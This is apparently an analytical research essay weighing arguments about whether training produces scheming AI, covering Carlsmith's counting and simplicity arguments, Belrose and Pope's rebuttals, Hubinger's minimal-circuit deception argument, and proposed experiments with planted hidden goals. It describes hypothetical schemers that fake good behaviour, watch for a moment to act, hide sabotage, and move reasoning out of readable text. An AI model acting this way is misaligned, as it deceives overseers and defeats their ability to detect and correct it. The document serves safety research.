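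Vendrov gives the "3n+1" rule as an example of a simple program with unpredictable behaviour. The rule is to halve a number if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat. Reaching 1 takes 10 steps from 26, 111 steps from 27, and 18 steps from 28. A program that counts these steps fits on a few lines, but a network with 50 layers can't carry out 111 steps one after another in a single pass. Conversely, a weighted sum with 10,000 random weights is one of the easiest things for a network to compute, but any program for it has to list all 10,000 weights.

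The most direct evidence counts against the premise. Ordinary training moved the small networks trained on formal languages away from compact, correct solutions. The core of image classifiers also grows as the networks get wider, which fits poorly with a strong preference for compactness.

Grokking supports the compression argument better, although training favored the general rule there because it needed smaller weights, not because it had a shorter program. The experiments also didn't compare search with a set of direct rules. They support the idea that training often favors a rule over a lookup table, which is a much weaker claim than Wentworth's that we can rule out a collection of situation-specific rules.

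### Idle layers and written reasoning

Layer-skipping experiments can show that some layers have room for the extra computation that inner search might need, but not that any search takes place there. The late layers of Llama 3.1 70B still improve the prediction of the current token, so a search that took over those layers would raise the pre-training loss unless it improved the predictions by at least as much.

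A search whose steps depend on one another should use more layers on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found no such increase in pre-trained models, which is mild evidence against this kind of search within a single token. Their measurements could have missed a search that always uses the same number of layers or one that considers many candidates in parallel.

Vendrov's budget applies to one pass through the network, but a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens makes 10,000 passes and can store intermediate results in its own text. When the reward ignores length, computation is therefore much less scarce than Vendrov assumed. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that the ability to save and recall information would favour inner search, because it gives slow procedures time to finish.

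If trying several approaches in its written reasoning leads a model to more correct answers, reinforcement learning will strengthen that habit however long its description is, so this kind of search doesn't depend on the compression argument. It is also less hidden than search inside the layers, because developers can read the text, as long as the text reflects how the model reaches its answer.

### Whether the smallest circuit can be deceptive

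Search and deception both take computation, so developers might hope to prevent them by penalising computation. In *Open question*, Christiano (2018) posed a theoretical version of this problem, asking whether the smallest circuit for a task could contain a "daemon", an unintended agent that makes good predictions only as long as this serves its own goals. A circuit here is a fixed arrangement of logic gates without loops, and the smallest one has the fewest gates. A deceptive circuit has to check whether it is still in training, so a circuit that simply does the task without this check ought to be smaller.

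Hubinger and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that the smallest circuit for a task can't be a mesa-optimiser. Later that year, Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, gave an argument for the opposite worry:

1. Take a set of tasks so varied that the smallest circuit able to do them all is one that learns. For each task, it finds a suitable policy and then runs it.
2. Suppose that for at least one task, the policy it finds is deceptive.
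3. Combine all the tasks into a single task that begins by choosing one of them at random. The smallest circuit for the combined task is the same learning circuit, so it is deceptive on some inputs.

The size penalty applies to the circuit that learns, not to the policies it finds, so the smallest such circuit may find a policy that is larger than necessary.

The argument's weakness is how much it assumes. A commenter noted that the proof uses no specific feature of deception and would work for any other property of a policy. Another asked why the smallest circuit would learn policies at all instead of having them built in. Hubinger answered that built-in policies take up more space with every task, while a learning procedure doesn't grow. For instance, it is hard to imagine a table of answers beating something like gradient descent at finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function.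 That is a good answer if the set of tasks is large enough, but the argument still assumes that one of the learned policies is deceptive. The only support for that assumption is a theoretical argument that the simplest programs for complex tasks tend to be deceptive.

Neither the hope nor the counterexample describes networks trained today, because ordinary training doesn't minimise the number of gates. The measured slack suggests that trained networks use far more gates than the minimum. The question matters mainly for proposals to penalise computation. Hubinger concludes that such a penalty can't be the whole solution to deception but might be part of one.

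### Counting the goals that lead to scheming

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, estimates about a 25% chance that training by roughly current methods would produce a schemer. The estimate assumes the model is coherently goal-directed, is somewhat more capable than humans, and understands its own situation. Much of his concern comes from how many goals could motivate scheming.

The model rewarded for collecting gold coins can earn full reward without scheming only if it wants coins, something that nearly always comes with coins, or the reward itself. A schemer could want to maximize paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as its goal extends beyond training and behaving well now is a good way to gain power later. More goals lead to scheming than to full reward without scheming, so, other things being equal, training should produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument.

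Carlsmith doesn't accept the counting argument as it stands, because training doesn't choose goals at random. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, a random choice would almost certainly produce a schemer. But if each training step can halve the set of possible goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome those odds, and a large training run may have a million. He also compares the problem to guessing where Bob went for dinner. Knowing that there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one doesn't help much if Bob might prefer Mexican food. Carlsmith therefore relies on a "hazy" version, in which the many routes to scheming are a reason to take scheming seriously unless something rules it out.

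Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, think the hazy version fails too. They apply the same reasoning to a network trained on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems, and nearly all the functions that get the 992 right get most of the others wrong. By this reasoning, the network should fail on new problems, but in practice networks learn to add. Training can also find bad solutions. Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained classifiers to fail on unseen data. The resulting networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but less than 53% accuracy on a test where guessing gives 50%, while ordinary training reached 98.5%. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

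Their parody is a good refutation of the strict argument, which assumes that training is equally likely to produce any successful model. It works less well against the possibility of scheming, because a competent schemer also does well on new test problems. Good results on unseen data show that training favours behaviour that carries over to similar situations, and pretending to want what the graders want carries over very well.

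In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, discussed under Belrose and Pope's post, a game-playing agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. It learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed this, because going right then earned less than finding the coin. Low reward slack helps in such cases, but it doesn't help distinguish a model that wants coins from a schemer that collects every coin for now, since both earn the maximum. Before a model understands that it is in training, however, pursuing a schemer's goal will sometimes earn it less reward. Carlsmith sees this as a chance for training to remove such goals early.

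Belrose and Pope also object that counting gives different answers depending on how one divides the possibilities. Several replies to their post proposed weighting each goal by its simplicity, which would make the counting argument and the simplicity argument two versions of the same argument. This avoids the inconsistency, but the conclusion then depends on the weights, and nobody in that exchange had measured them. The dispute continues, and a May 2026 forum post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, sets out the general form of such arguments again.

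### The advantage of a simpler goal

Many goals could motivate scheming, so a schemer's goal can be very simple, while a model that sincerely follows instructions may need a more complicated goal. If training favours simplicity, this difference gives schemers an advantage. Carlsmith estimates how large that advantage could be.

He assumes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts like honesty. Each concept then takes up at most a million parameters, a millionth of the model. But a schemer also needs a concept of honesty in order to fake it, so it saves only on whatever makes the model pursue one concept instead of another. If the model represents 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a quadrillion, 50 bits are enough to identify any one of them. At one bit per parameter, the largest likely saving is 50 parameters. At the storage capacities measured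 in small models, 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, it would be between 14 and 25. Reinforcement learning has also succeeded with only 13 adjustable parameters, which suggests that redirecting a model's existing abilities takes very few.

Whether such a small saving matters depends on parameter slack, and the two main reasons to expect a preference for simplicity require opposite amounts of it. The reason Carlsmith finds most plausible is that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other uses and so earns more reward. This requires parameters to be scarce, and even then, freeing 50 out of a trillion would add almost no reward.

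The other reason, degeneracy, is strongest when the network has spare parameters. Each free bit doubles the number of settings that produce the model, so 50 free bits would favour the schemer by a factor of 2⁵⁰, however large the network is. This advantage is fixed, whereas in Bayesian learning a difference in loss counts again with every data point. If scheming raised the loss by just 0.001 per data point, about 35,000 data points would cancel a factor of 2⁵⁰. The comparison is rough, because gradient descent may not behave like Bayesian learning, but it suggests that the simplicity of a schemer's goal matters much less than whether scheming reduces reward.

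Carlsmith also points out that if training favoured simple goals very strongly, and "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training should produce models with that goal even if the training only involved gold coins. He finds this hard to believe. One could reply that goals connected with the training task are simpler for the model to adopt, but that would also be true of the intended goal.

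Belrose and Pope doubt that a network would have a separate place for its goal. They argue that a general planner that can serve any goal has to store information irrelevant to the current one, while specialised habits need less storage. This is also an objection to Wentworth's general-purpose planner, and it is strongest when the network has little storage slack.

### The cost of a schemer's extra reasoning

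A schemer has to do work that a model that simply aims to do the task does not. It has to work out that behaving well serves its long-term goal, and it has to keep checking whether the time has come to act, without falling for its developers' traps. If it sabotages its work in the meantime, it also has to hide the sabotage.

Carlsmith compares the extra reasoning a schemer does with the advantage of a simpler goal. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can carry out at most 10,000 steps in sequence. If a schemer needs ten of those steps to decide to behave well, the decision uses about 0.1% of its computation, while the simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of its parameters. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably matters more.

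That may well be right, but the two percentages don't establish it, because 1% of a network's computation and 1% of its parameters can differ greatly in their effect on reward. The estimate also assumes that the model can't begin its task until it has finished reasoning about its goal. As Carlsmith acknowledges, a network might do both in parallel, or remember its conclusion instead of deriving it again each time. If it has idle layers or neurons, it could use them for the extra reasoning without taking computation away from the task.

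A model can add a few sentences about long-term plans to its written reasoning without lowering its reward, unless the reward penalises length, but someone might read them. A length penalty would discourage these sentences, but it might also move a scheming model's reasoning from the text into its layers, where nobody can read it directly.

Reward slack determines how strongly training responds to any reward the schemer still loses through its extra reasoning. If that reasoning lowered the reward by 0.001, for example, a KL penalty with β = 0.1 would leave the schemer's odds almost unchanged even at the optimum. Carlsmith says that larger influences could easily outweigh differences in both simplicity and computation, such as when developers stop training or how much space they give the model for its reasoning.

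Belrose and Pope add that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make it hard for training to build in long chains of reasoning. That counts against scheming while computing a single token, but a model that writes its reasoning down can reason at length without the depth. They also argue that training favours functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, while a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it sees an opportunity. Language models already have to react sharply to small changes, such as an added "not", so this preference can't be very strict.

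Carlsmith mentions another possible disadvantage of models that behave well only in pursuit of a distant goal, though he gives it little weight. A model whose habits and preferences all concern its task might outperform them, just as someone who loves stacking bricks will probably do it better for a million years than someone who does it only to buy paperclips at the end. This would matter most when reward slack is low and training can detect small differences in skill.

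### Observations that would test the premises

The premises differ in how much evidence they have, and each calls for a different kind of experiment.

| Premise | Evidence so far | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training favours short programs | Mostly negative, from small networks on formal languages | Ordinary training settles on a short program even when a longer one is just as accurate and runs faster | Larger networks also move away from a short, correct program when training starts there |
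| Search is worth its computation | Plausible for written reasoning; skipping layers can't settle it for a single token | Changing one internal representation of a goal redirects a model's plans on many different tasks | Every task needs its own separate change |
| The number of possible goals makes scheming likely | None from counting alone | Repeated training runs often produce hidden goals, and these vary widely | Many runs produce none, under tests that reliably find hidden goals planted on purpose |
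| A schemer's simpler goal is an advantage | Only rough estimates, which suggest a tiny saving | Hidden goals turn out to be simple and unrelated to the training task | Simple goals are no easier to instil than complicated ones the model already understands |
| Scheming costs reward | Only rough estimates | Models with a planted hidden goal score lower than otherwise identical ones, especially with little room to reason | They score the same even when computation is tight |

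Planted goals are necessary in some of these tests because a schemer can score as well as an honest model. Developers would first train some models to hide a known goal, then check whether their methods can find it. A planted goal may be easier to detect than one that arises by itself, so a method that passes this check could still miss a real schemer. A method that fails the check can't provide evidence that a model has no hidden goal.
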